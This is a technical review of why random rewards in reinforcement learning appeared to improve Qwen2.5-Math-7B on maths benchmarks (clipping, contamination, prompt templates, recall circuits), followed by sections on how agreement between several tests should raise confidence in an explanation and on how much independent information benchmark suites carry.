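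In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping can add to the quantity that GRPO maximises, and conclude that this contribution is too small to be a useful learning signal. On their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but this alone doesn't improve the score.

Both results could be right. Removing clipping also makes training unstable, so the gain could disappear even if clipping was not its source.

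Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already accurate. If rewards are assigned by coin toss, a model that gets 12 of 16 attempts right has two wrong ones rewarded on average, while a model that gets only four right has six. This plausibly explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain what would make those models improve.

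### Had the model seen the problems?

Contamination is a different kind of explanation. Qwen2.5's training text came from the web, where benchmark problems circulate with their solutions, so random rewards might have led the model to repeat memorised answers. Alibaba has not released that text, so outsiders cannot search it or retrain the model without the suspected passages.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination with partial-prompt completion, giving a model the first 60 percent of each problem, letting it continue with its most probable tokens, and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly.

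| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % completed exactly | Llama3.1-8B, % completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC, another American competition | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH500 problems, even though the prompts left out information. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, the figure fell to 2.0 percent. This is strong evidence that many MATH500 problems were in Qwen's training text, because if it were just better than Llama at guessing how problems end, it would have completed some of the newer ones too.

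The test needs these comparisons because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80 percent of each problem, Llama3.1-8B completed the rest exactly for 17.8 percent of MATH500 problems and 10 percent of AIME 2025 problems. The test also can't show that the model uses its memory when it sees a whole problem, because it may still work out the answer to a problem it has memorised.

To find out whether memory was responsible for the gain, the experimenters repeated the reinforcement learning with arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. Each was a random expression with 5 or 10 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often had many decimal places, so exact matches were rare. The correct reward therefore gave partial credit for being close:

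reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right one, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were small. Reversing the reward quickly ruined performance.

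*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation, because a strong model should also have benefited from random rewards on the new problems. The results do rule out the simple claim that random rewards help a strong model with any kind of mathematics. But besides being new, the problems differed from those in MATH500 because they were long calculations with decimal answers, and writing Python is little help with those when the model has to make up the output. We would therefore expect no gain if the model had no memorised answers to recall, but also if it had no better method to switch to.

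The AIME results from Shao and colleagues are a closer comparison because the two years have the same format and similar difficulty. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. We would expect this difference if the model had been trained on the 2024 problems, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the 2024 gain is about three problems and the largest 2025 gain is between one and two.

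By contrast, Shao and colleagues report that the model usually stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which recall of the old answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when the problems had a new storyline, so they suspect that its training text contained many solutions in code. The model may therefore have memorised ways of solving familiar problems as well as particular answers, and those methods would help with some new problems but not others.

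### What the chat template accounts for

Both explanations assume a gain of about 21 points, but much of it may come from how Shao and colleagues measured the starting score. They used Qwen's official system prompt and got 49.4 percent, close to Liu and colleagues' score with the Qwen chat template. When Liu and colleagues prompted the model with only the question, it scored 69.0 percent, almost as much as the 70.8 percent it reached after training with random rewards.

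With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 70 percent is about two points, so 69.0 and 70.8 are indistinguishable. On this comparison, random rewards mainly taught the model to perform as well with the template as it already did without it. The two numbers come from different labs, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* made the same comparison within a single study and also found that the trained model only matched the score it had originally achieved without the template. Correct rewards raised the score to 78.5 percent, which the template can't explain.

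A different prompt can have nearly the same effect as the training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's team, reports that a passage of irrelevant placeholder text raised the MATH500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose gains from reinforcement learning they attribute to poorly measured baselines. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved, since prompting requires no additional training.

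On this evidence, most of the 21.4 points did not come from a new capability, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve those problems under other conditions. Its mathematical ability originated earlier in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, that it changes the model's final choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

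The template also helps explain a result that contamination alone cannot. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave the same training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned on conversations in the template, and random rewards barely improved it. This version had the same pre-training and presumably memorised the same problems, so memorisation is not enough to produce a large gain. A large gain also requires some obstacle that training can remove.

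*Reasoning or Memorization?* treats the model's return to its no-template score as a sign of recall, but a model that had worked out every answer would return to that score too. The template also doesn't explain how random updates taught the model to cope with it. Clipping might have done so by favouring the model's most probable way of answering, but none of these experiments separates that effect from the others.

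### A circuit for recall

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalls answers, some of its parts must do the recalling. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts by comparing the original model with copies that had learned from spurious rewards.

The first test measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. As Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH500 but rose on the questions and answers taken together. In Llama, both rose. These results make it unlikely that Qwen had simply become a better language model.

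Yan and colleagues then used activation patching and other methods to locate the change. They conclude that MLPs in layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer, and that later layers adapt to this signal. To test the claim, they restored the original weights in those MLPs, left the rest of the trained model unchanged, and ran it on "leaked" questions, defined as those the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards.

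| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | % correct on leaked MATH500 questions |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 98 |
| Original MLPs in layers 21 and 22 | 92 |
| Original MLPs in layers 18 to 20 | 86 |
| Original model | 78 |
| Random weights in the MLPs of layers 18 to 20 | 34 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added, but accuracy on comparable LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70 percent. If those layers had only learned a better answer format, restoring them should have lowered the score on both benchmarks. But LiveMathBench has just 100 questions, and only some of them went from wrong to right, so a moderate drop would be easy to miss.

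The main weakness is the definition of a leaked question. A question can also go from wrong to right because the model switched to code, learned to cope with the template, or had better luck. The original model scored 78 percent on questions it had supposedly got wrong, so whether it answers many of them correctly must depend on chance or test conditions. In the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4 percent of the problems in MinervaMath, Yan and colleagues' other main example of a contaminated benchmark.

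Another of their experiments better indicates how much of the gain depends on this circuit. They trained a probe on layer 19 to flag questions that seemed to involve recall, then halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever the probe flagged a question. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The probe flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

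This is good evidence that some of the gain depended on activity that is more common with older problems. But 109 of the 128 improvements remained. The model may have recalled those answers using other neurons, or it may not have been recalling them at all. Finding where a change happens also doesn't show what kind of change it is, since a switch to code would have to happen somewhere in the network too.

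### Gains on new problems

Contamination was a natural explanation while the gains seemed confined to Qwen2.5. Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, although they tested these mainly on MATH500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards could help a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle. So the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it depends heavily on the combination of model and task.

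Mao and colleagues trained a series of OLMo-2 checkpoints on newly generated school-maths problems, which no model could have memorised, with both correct and random rewards. For checkpoints from early in pre-training, neither kind of reward helped much. For later ones, correct rewards began to work while random ones remained weak. For checkpoints from soon after the start of mid-training, when the developers switched to a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, random rewards produced large gains in some runs. Yan and colleagues had found no sign of memorised benchmark problems in a finished OLMo-2 model, so leaked answers can't explain these gains.

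The gains from random rewards could still come from a broader familiarity with the type of problem being tested. The mid-training texts were partly selected to help with particular tasks, and may have included many problems of the same type. A model that had learned the style of these problems might benefit from random rewards without having seen any of the test questions.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many of a model's attempts are correct. They took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from five billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint generate a set of attempts and assigned the rewards at random. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, using the same attempts and rewards for both checkpoints, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and set.

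| Checkpoint that wrote the attempts | Checkpoint that learned from them | Starting score (%) | Best final score (%) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of attempts. Both checkpoints received the same attempts, so the quality of the attempts can't explain why one gained more than the other. It may explain why both gained more from the set that the better checkpoint wrote.

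However, the best runs exaggerate the difference between the checkpoints. A mean gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs is 72 points in total, and 66.5 of those came from the run that ended at 80.0 percent. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, hardly more than the pre-training checkpoint's runs. In the runs that used attempts written by the mid-training checkpoint, the difference doesn't depend on one run. Without the best run in each group, the mid-training checkpoint still gained about 11.7 points on average and the pre-training checkpoint about 2.3.

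But in that comparison, the mid-training checkpoint learned from its own attempts and the pre-training checkpoint learned from another model's, which might have given the mid-training checkpoint an advantage. The pre-training checkpoint did worse when it learned from its own attempts, which is evidence against such an advantage, but those attempts were also less often correct. A fairer test would train both checkpoints on attempts of similar quality from a third model.

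Mao and colleagues explain the difference with "reachability", which they define as the highest expected performance a model can attain with a given budget and set of training methods. Two checkpoints can have the same score but different reachability. For example, two checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic, but with correct rewards the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. Because reachability is defined by expected performance, mean results would be better evidence than best runs.

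Reachability helps describe what needs explaining, but it doesn't identify a cause. Saying that the mid-training checkpoint improved because it had higher reachability is close to saying that it improved because it was able to. The speed of the change is more informative. Five billion tokens is only about 0.1 percent of the training the model had already had, so the amount of training is an unlikely cause. The new texts and any change in the learning rate at the same point are more likely causes.

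### What would settle the dispute

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Even the basic effect is disputed. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

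For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the template best explains the size of the gain, and contamination plausibly explains some of the answers the model recovered. Neither explains why clipping seemed to matter, or why OLMo-2 began to respond to random rewards so soon after mid-training started.

OLMo-2 would suit a direct test because its training data is public. Researchers could repeat its mid-training with and without a set of benchmark problems and their solutions, then train both versions with random rewards. They could do this with and without clipping, and use a chat template in only half of the tests. If only the version that had seen the problems improved on them, that would be strong evidence for contamination. If both improved equally, but only inside the template, contamination wouldn't be needed to explain the improvement. Each combination would need many runs, because in Mao and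 colleagues' experiment one of 16 runs produced almost all of one group's average gain.

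## When does agreement between tests strengthen an explanation?

When no single result settles why a model has a capability, researchers usually point to several results that agree. Agreement can make an explanation far more credible than any one result could, but it can add almost nothing if a single mistake could have produced all the results.

Suppose a developer thinks its models get their mathematical ability from worked solutions in the training text. It adds more worked solutions, retrains a model, and finds that scores rise on four benchmarks. How much more confident should the developer be in its explanation than if scores had risen on only one?

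### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. A test result changes the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), which is how much more probable the result is if the explanation is true than if it is false. With n results,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

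where the prior odds are the odds before the tests and the posterior odds are the odds after them.

This rule requires the tests to be conditionally independent. Given that the explanation is true, the result of one test must not change the probability of any result on another, and the same must hold given that the explanation is false. The results can still be related when we don't know whether the explanation is true. If worked solutions might help with mathematics in general, a gain on one benchmark makes a gain on the next more likely, and the rule already allows for this.

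Suppose the developer initially gives the explanation a 20 percent probability of being true. Each benchmark would show a gain with probability 0.9 if the explanation is true and 0.3 if it is false, because scores can also rise for other reasons, such as the extra training. Each gain therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3. One gain raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43 percent. Four independent gains multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, raising them to 20.25, a probability of 95 percent.

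### A fault that all four benchmarks share

Now suppose that, if the explanation is false, there is a 25 percent chance of a fault that affects all four benchmarks, such as new training text that contains their questions. Each benchmark has a 90 percent chance of showing a gain if the fault is present and a 10 percent chance if it is absent.

Taken one at a time, the benchmarks look the same as before, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the probability of four gains if the explanation is false is now

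0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164

whereas for independent benchmarks it was 0.3⁴, or 0.008. If the explanation is true, the probability is still 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The likelihood ratio for all four gains is therefore about 4, and the posterior probability is 50 percent.

| Number of gains | Ratio if independent | Posterior | Ratio with a possible shared fault | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% | 3.00 | 43% |
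| 2 | 9 | 69% | 3.86 | 49% |
| 3 | 27 | 87% | 3.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 81 | 95% | 4.00 | 50% |

When tests may share a fault, nearly all the support for an explanation comes from the first gain. After a few gains, the only plausible possibilities are that the explanation is true, or that it is false and the fault is present. Each had a prior probability of 20 percent, since the fault had a 25 percent chance of being present in the 80 percent of cases where the explanation is false. Further gains are equally likely under both, so a hundred more benchmarks with the same weakness would leave the developer at 50 percent. In general, if the chance of the fault is f, no number of gains can multiply the explanation's odds by more than 1/f. Even a 5 percent chance of a shared fault limits the increase to a factor of 20.

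A different kind of test can avoid this limit. Suppose the developer writes new problems after training ends, so that the fault can't affect them, and the model shows a gain on these with probability 0.9 if the explanation is true and 0.1 if it is false. A gain then multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the explanation's probability from 50 to 90 percent. If there is no gain, the probability falls to 10 percent. A fifth benchmark with the same fault would have raised the probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

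The answer depends heavily on the 25 percent, which is a judgement, although measured correlations between benchmarks can help to inform it.

### Different methods with a common weak point

One precaution is to use methods that rely on different materials, theories or assumptions. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence and argue that it doesn't guarantee the probabilistic independence that the multiplication rule needs. Many philosophers of science have assumed that agreement between such methods, which they call "robustness", always supports a hypothesis.

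Researchers can also easily overestimate how different their methods are. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They observed it in several species with light and electron microscopes, and biochemists later purified it. But the original evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing samples, and most scientists came to think the structure was an artefact.

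A conclusion can be true even if all the tests supporting it share a weak point. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another, including the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and reaction to enzymes. Critics pointed out that all six came from the same purified material, which could have contained up to 5 percent protein without anyone detecting it. Biologists now accept that the substance was DNA, but the criticism was reasonable at the time.

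Stegenga and Menon say that a shared assumption is a problem only when there is a real chance that it is wrong. All four benchmarks in the developer's test rely on a computer to add up the marks, but the chance of an error there is too small to matter.

Two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but count against it together, even when they come from entirely different methods. For example, suppose a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of whom live in La Jolla, a neighbourhood of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood.

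| Share of suspects with | From La Jolla | From elsewhere | Probability that the murderer is from La Jolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 20% | 40% | 33% |

Hair analysis and blood typing share no relevant assumptions, but the hair and blood traits they detect rarely occur together in suspects from La Jolla. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived. The same could be true of an explanation of a capability if it implied that models that improve on one benchmark usually get worse on another. Gains on both would then be evidence against the explanation.

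To rule out such cases, we need to know how the results would be related if the explanation were true and if it were false. Stegenga and Menon acknowledge that experimenters often won't know this. Even when conditional independence holds, it guarantees only that two supporting results together support the explanation more than either does alone, and the increase can be small.

### When more variety lowers confidence

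According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier find exceptions for two kinds of variety: sources that may be unreliable for different reasons, and sources that test different consequences of the hypothesis.

We can restate one of their examples in terms of a harness. An explanation has a prior probability of 50 percent and predicts two striking results. Each result has a 33 percent chance of occurring if the explanation is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. The harness that checks for them has a 75 percent chance of working. If it is broken, it gives the same answer every time, and that answer has a 33 percent chance of being yes. One yes raises the probability of the explanation to 79 percent. The table shows how a second yes changes that probability.

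| Source of the second yes | Probability of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Same harness, same result checked again | 79% |
| Same harness, different result | 67% |
| Independent harness, same result | 94% |
| Independent harness, different result | 93% |

Checking the same result again with the same harness gives no new information, because the answer can't change. If the same harness returns a positive answer for a different result, confidence in the explanation falls. Both striking results are unlikely to occur even if the explanation is true, so two positive answers are a sign that the harness always returns a positive answer. The probability of that fault rises from 39 to 67 percent. Claveau and Grenier calculate the cases with a shared harness, and the other two cases follow from their formulas.

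In this example, a second harness is much more useful than a second kind of test. In Claveau and Grenier's model, completely independent sources always gave more support than completely shared ones, but a partial increase in independence sometimes reduced support. When the source was shared, testing a different consequence was worse than repeating the old test in 28 percent of the range of values they considered. Some of those values are more realistic than others, so 28 percent isn't the probability of meeting such a case in practice. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is acceptable as a rule of thumb.

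### Excluding a live rival

Another approach starts with alternative explanations. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving erratically in water. Later experimenters saw the same motion with other particles and fluids, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited this as evidence that molecules in the fluid were striking the particles.

Schupbach points out in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that these experiments weren't conditionally independent. If the molecular explanation were false, the motion might come from a vital force in pollen, and seeing it in one kind of pollen would make it more likely in another. Yet the experiments together were good evidence for the molecular explanation, so he thinks conditional independence can't explain why they were convincing.

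*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) sets out Schupbach's later account. Suppose the preferred explanation and a rival both account for the results so far. A new result supports the preferred explanation if it is very likely under that explanation and very unlikely under the rival. For example, the finding that inorganic particles moved in the same way as pollen grains counted against a vital force in pollen, which tests on more kinds of pollen could not have done.

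The developer's fifth test works the same way. A shared fault explains the four gains just as well as the worked solutions do, but it doesn't predict a gain on the new problems. This account is easier to use than the multiplication rule because the developer only has to name a rival explanation and find a test that it would fail. However, it doesn't protect against a rival that nobody has thought of.

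Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, keeps the probabilities but drops the requirement of strict independence. For any two results,

joint LR = (S if true ÷ S if false) × LR₁ × LR₂

Here S is the probability that both results occur, divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent. For two of the four benchmarks, S is 1 if the explanation is true. If it is false, both show a gain with probability 0.21 instead of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so S is 2.33. The joint ratio is therefore 9 ÷ 2.33 = 3.86, as in the table of gains.

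The formula also implies that agreement is stronger evidence when tests are less likely to mislead together than independent tests would be. Suppose the main rival is that the training text contained the questions from one of two benchmarks, but probably not both. If the explanation is false, each benchmark might still show a gain with probability 0.3, but both might do so with probability only 0.03. Gains on both would then have a ratio of 0.81 ÷ 0.03 = 27, three times the ratio for independent benchmarks.

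Dethier argues that robustness supports a hypothesis in the same way whether the results come from experiments or from models of the thing under study. This matters when researchers use small networks as models of large ones. Harris objects that agreement between models is a fact about the models. To explain it by a fact about the thing under study, we must also assume that the models are adequate for the question. Dethier can reply that doubts about adequacy already lower the likelihood ratios, just as doubts about a measuring instrument do.

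Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, takes a position between them. When modellers derive a result without an assumption they thought it depended on, they should become more confident that it depends on what the models still have in common. But this concerns only what follows from the models. To support a claim about the world, the common part also needs a connection to empirical evidence.

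### Protecting a claim from a failed assumption

Agreement between tests can be valuable even if it doesn't make the evidence stronger. In *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, Staley (2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security. Security is how well a claim about the evidence holds up if one of its assumptions is wrong. A second test can improve security by supporting an assumption behind the first test, or by providing a backup that doesn't need that assumption. Staley compares this to an engineer using spare material on a bridge, either to reinforce the existing supports or to build extra ones.

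Neither use works if the tests would agree anyway. In one of Staley's examples, two particle detectors use different technology but rely on the same shielding. If unwanted particles get through the shielding, both detectors give a signal. He therefore recommends discriminant validation, which means checking that the tests stop agreeing when what they are supposed to detect is absent.

The developer could do this by retraining the model with irrelevant text in place of the added worked solutions, while keeping anything else that might have caused the fault. Suppose the fault is equally likely whether or not the explanation is true, and the developer uses one of the four benchmarks for this check. That benchmark would show a gain with probability 0.9 if the fault is present and 0.1 if it isn't. If it shows no gain, the probability of the explanation rises from 50 to 87 percent. This increase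 is nearly as large as the one from the fifth test, even though the benchmark is one of those under suspicion.

### Six lines of evidence for induction heads

Research on in-context learning, in which a model uses its prompt to improve its later predictions, provides an example of several tests that agree. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most of this learning in large models might come from induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", then at the next "Mrs" an induction head finds what followed the previous one and makes "Dursley" more likely.

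This normally takes heads in two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. The induction head then uses that information to find the token that came after the previous "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They gave six arguments.

| Argument | Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
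| Timing | Induction heads form as in-context learning suddenly improves | Something else may cause both |
| Altered design | Making induction heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Large models may also use other mechanisms |
| Ablation | Removing the heads greatly reduces in-context learning in small models | There were no ablations of the full-scale models |
| Examples | The same heads also complete more abstract patterns | How much in-context learning this accounts for |
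| Mechanism | The way the heads work in small models could serve more general purposes | Whether large models use it for them |
| Continuity | Many measurements change smoothly from small to large models | Similar measurements can have different causes |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning remained weak.

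Olsson and colleagues recognised another possible explanation for the timing: models might learn at this point to combine information across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. This explanation predicts the same timing in every model with several layers, so finding that timing in more of them does not help rule it out.

Altering the model's design provides better evidence. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the information it uses to look up a token with that of the previous token, so that an induction head needed only one layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. An ability to combine layers can't explain an improvement in a model that has only one, so this result counts against the rival explanation, which more observations of the timing could not do.

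The ablation evidence is even stronger for the smallest models. In those with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. But for large models, Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational, and they described the overall case as circumstantial.

### The same question with a different measure

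The arguments from timing, altered design and ablation all relied on the difference in loss. Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a model does a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the loss because it didn't depend on a particular selection of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. When used to explain few-shot learning, the three arguments share that expectation as a weak point, much as the DNA experiments shared the purified sample.

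Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. FV heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate.

To find induction heads, the researchers repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that would come next if the pattern continued. To find FV heads, they gave the model ten examples made useless by shuffling the answers. They then inserted a head's average activity from prompts with the right answers and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly.

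The top 2 percent of heads by FV score and the top 2 percent by induction score didn't overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 percent in the others. But the scores were related. In most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on FV score.

Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the ablations but kept any head in the top 2 percent of the other type. The table summarises the results for the larger models.

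| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | Little change beyond the effect of removing random heads | Larger effect |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large fall | Smaller effect |

The first ablations had therefore credited induction heads with an effect that came largely from heads with both properties. Yin and Steinhardt think that earlier studies made the same mistake. Some of those studies had measured few-shot accuracy, which avoided the weakness in the choice of measure, and seemed to confirm that induction heads were important. But they didn't separate the two types of head, so their agreement with Olsson and colleagues had a different weakness.

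The comparison still favours FV heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, and selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. They used different tasks for selection and testing, but heads chosen for helping with some few-shot tasks can be expected to help with others. This difference in selection can't explain why removing induction heads had so little effect, but redundancy might, if FV heads can take over for them as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

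In the smallest model, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the gap widened as models grew. This weakens the argument from continuity, at least for few-shot learning.

For the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models, few-shot accuracy was the same kind of test as the developer's fifth benchmark, and the result went against the claim. But if the claim is about the difference in loss, using that measure isn't a fault, and the new ablations give the claim some further support. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. Stegenga and Menon point out that probabilistic independence is always relative to a hypothesis, so the same results can provide separate support for one claim about in-context learning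 and share a serious weakness as evidence for another.

Induction heads may also help explain how few-shot learning develops, even if they contribute little to it in a finished model. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy began to rise, while FV heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex FV mechanism. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

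## How much independent information do benchmark suites carry?

The developer who added worked solutions can use the scores of existing models to help judge how likely the four benchmarks are to share a fault. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on another, we can predict most of the second score from the first. Finding out whether a shared fault explains this agreement takes more work.

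### Counting the ways in which models differ

Effective dimensionality estimates how many separate axes of difference between models a set of scores contains. The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher standardises each column so that its variance is one. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each of these components has an eigenvalue, λ, which is the variance it accounts for. With k benchmarks,

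effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

The result is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and k if every component accounts for the same amount.

Suppose a suite has six benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation, r. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 5r and the other five are 1 − r. They add up to 6, and their squares add up to 6 + 30r², so the effective dimensionality is

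36 ÷ (6 + 30r²)

If every pair of benchmarks has correlation r, six benchmarks have an effective dimensionality of 6 when r = 0, about 2.7 when r = 0.5, and about 1.7 when r = 0.7. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly raises this number. For k benchmarks it is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r²), which can never exceed 1/r². At r = 0.7, a hundred benchmarks would have an effective dimensionality of only 2.0.

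### Six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied this measure to 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. Its main case study is the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked models by six scores: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (a mixture of hard tasks), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (science), MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and MMLU-Pro (14 academic subjects).

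Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Six benchmarks would have about the same effective dimensionality if every pair correlated at 0.7, but the actual correlations varied widely. IFEval and MuSR correlated at only 0.32. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96 overall and at least 0.88 in each of the seven subgroups of models that Sha and Zhao examined. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval changed it by 0.30.

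Tests of different subjects don't necessarily provide different information. The 14 subject scores in MMLU-Pro had an effective dimensionality of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics scores correlated at 0.99.

Sha and Zhao describe their measure as an upper bound because they usually calculate it from passes and failures on individual questions, where chance results create many small components that inflate the total. In simulated data with a known number of abilities, the measure was 1.5 to 8 times too high. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, scored 29, but only about eight of its components were larger than those in randomly shuffled data. The leaderboard's 1.7 could instead be too low, because it comes from six averages and averaging can hide differences within a benchmark. When Sha and Zhao split the six benchmarks into 43 subtasks, the figure was 4.5, though they had subtask scores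 from only 188 models.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. It ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 across the seven subgroups. When Sha and Zhao ordered the models by average score and took 500 at a time, it was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for those in the upper middle and 2.52 for the strongest. Similar models might be expected to give higher values, because a narrow range of overall ability leaves more room for other differences to show. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) offers some support. It applies the same formula to frontier models and gives values between 2.86 and 4.80 for several suites, including one with 12 benchmarks. But the pattern isn't universal. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, scores overlapped much more among the bottom 50 models than among the top 50.

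The leaderboard's models are also mostly old. A variant of Qwen2.5-72B ranks first when MMLU-Pro is left out, so the 1.7 may not apply to the models developers are now trying to explain. The 4,576 entries represent far fewer independent models, because many are fine-tuned or merged versions of the same few base models.

### A correlation that changes sign

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. MATH and MuSR correlated at about +0.50 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 among the 188 with scores for every subtask.

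Model size appears to explain little of this reversal, although Sha and Zhao attribute most of it to size. After they controlled for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the smaller set. It was also positive in all seven subgroups, some of which they defined by size. The smaller set over-represents well-known models, so the way those models were selected or trained is a more likely explanation.

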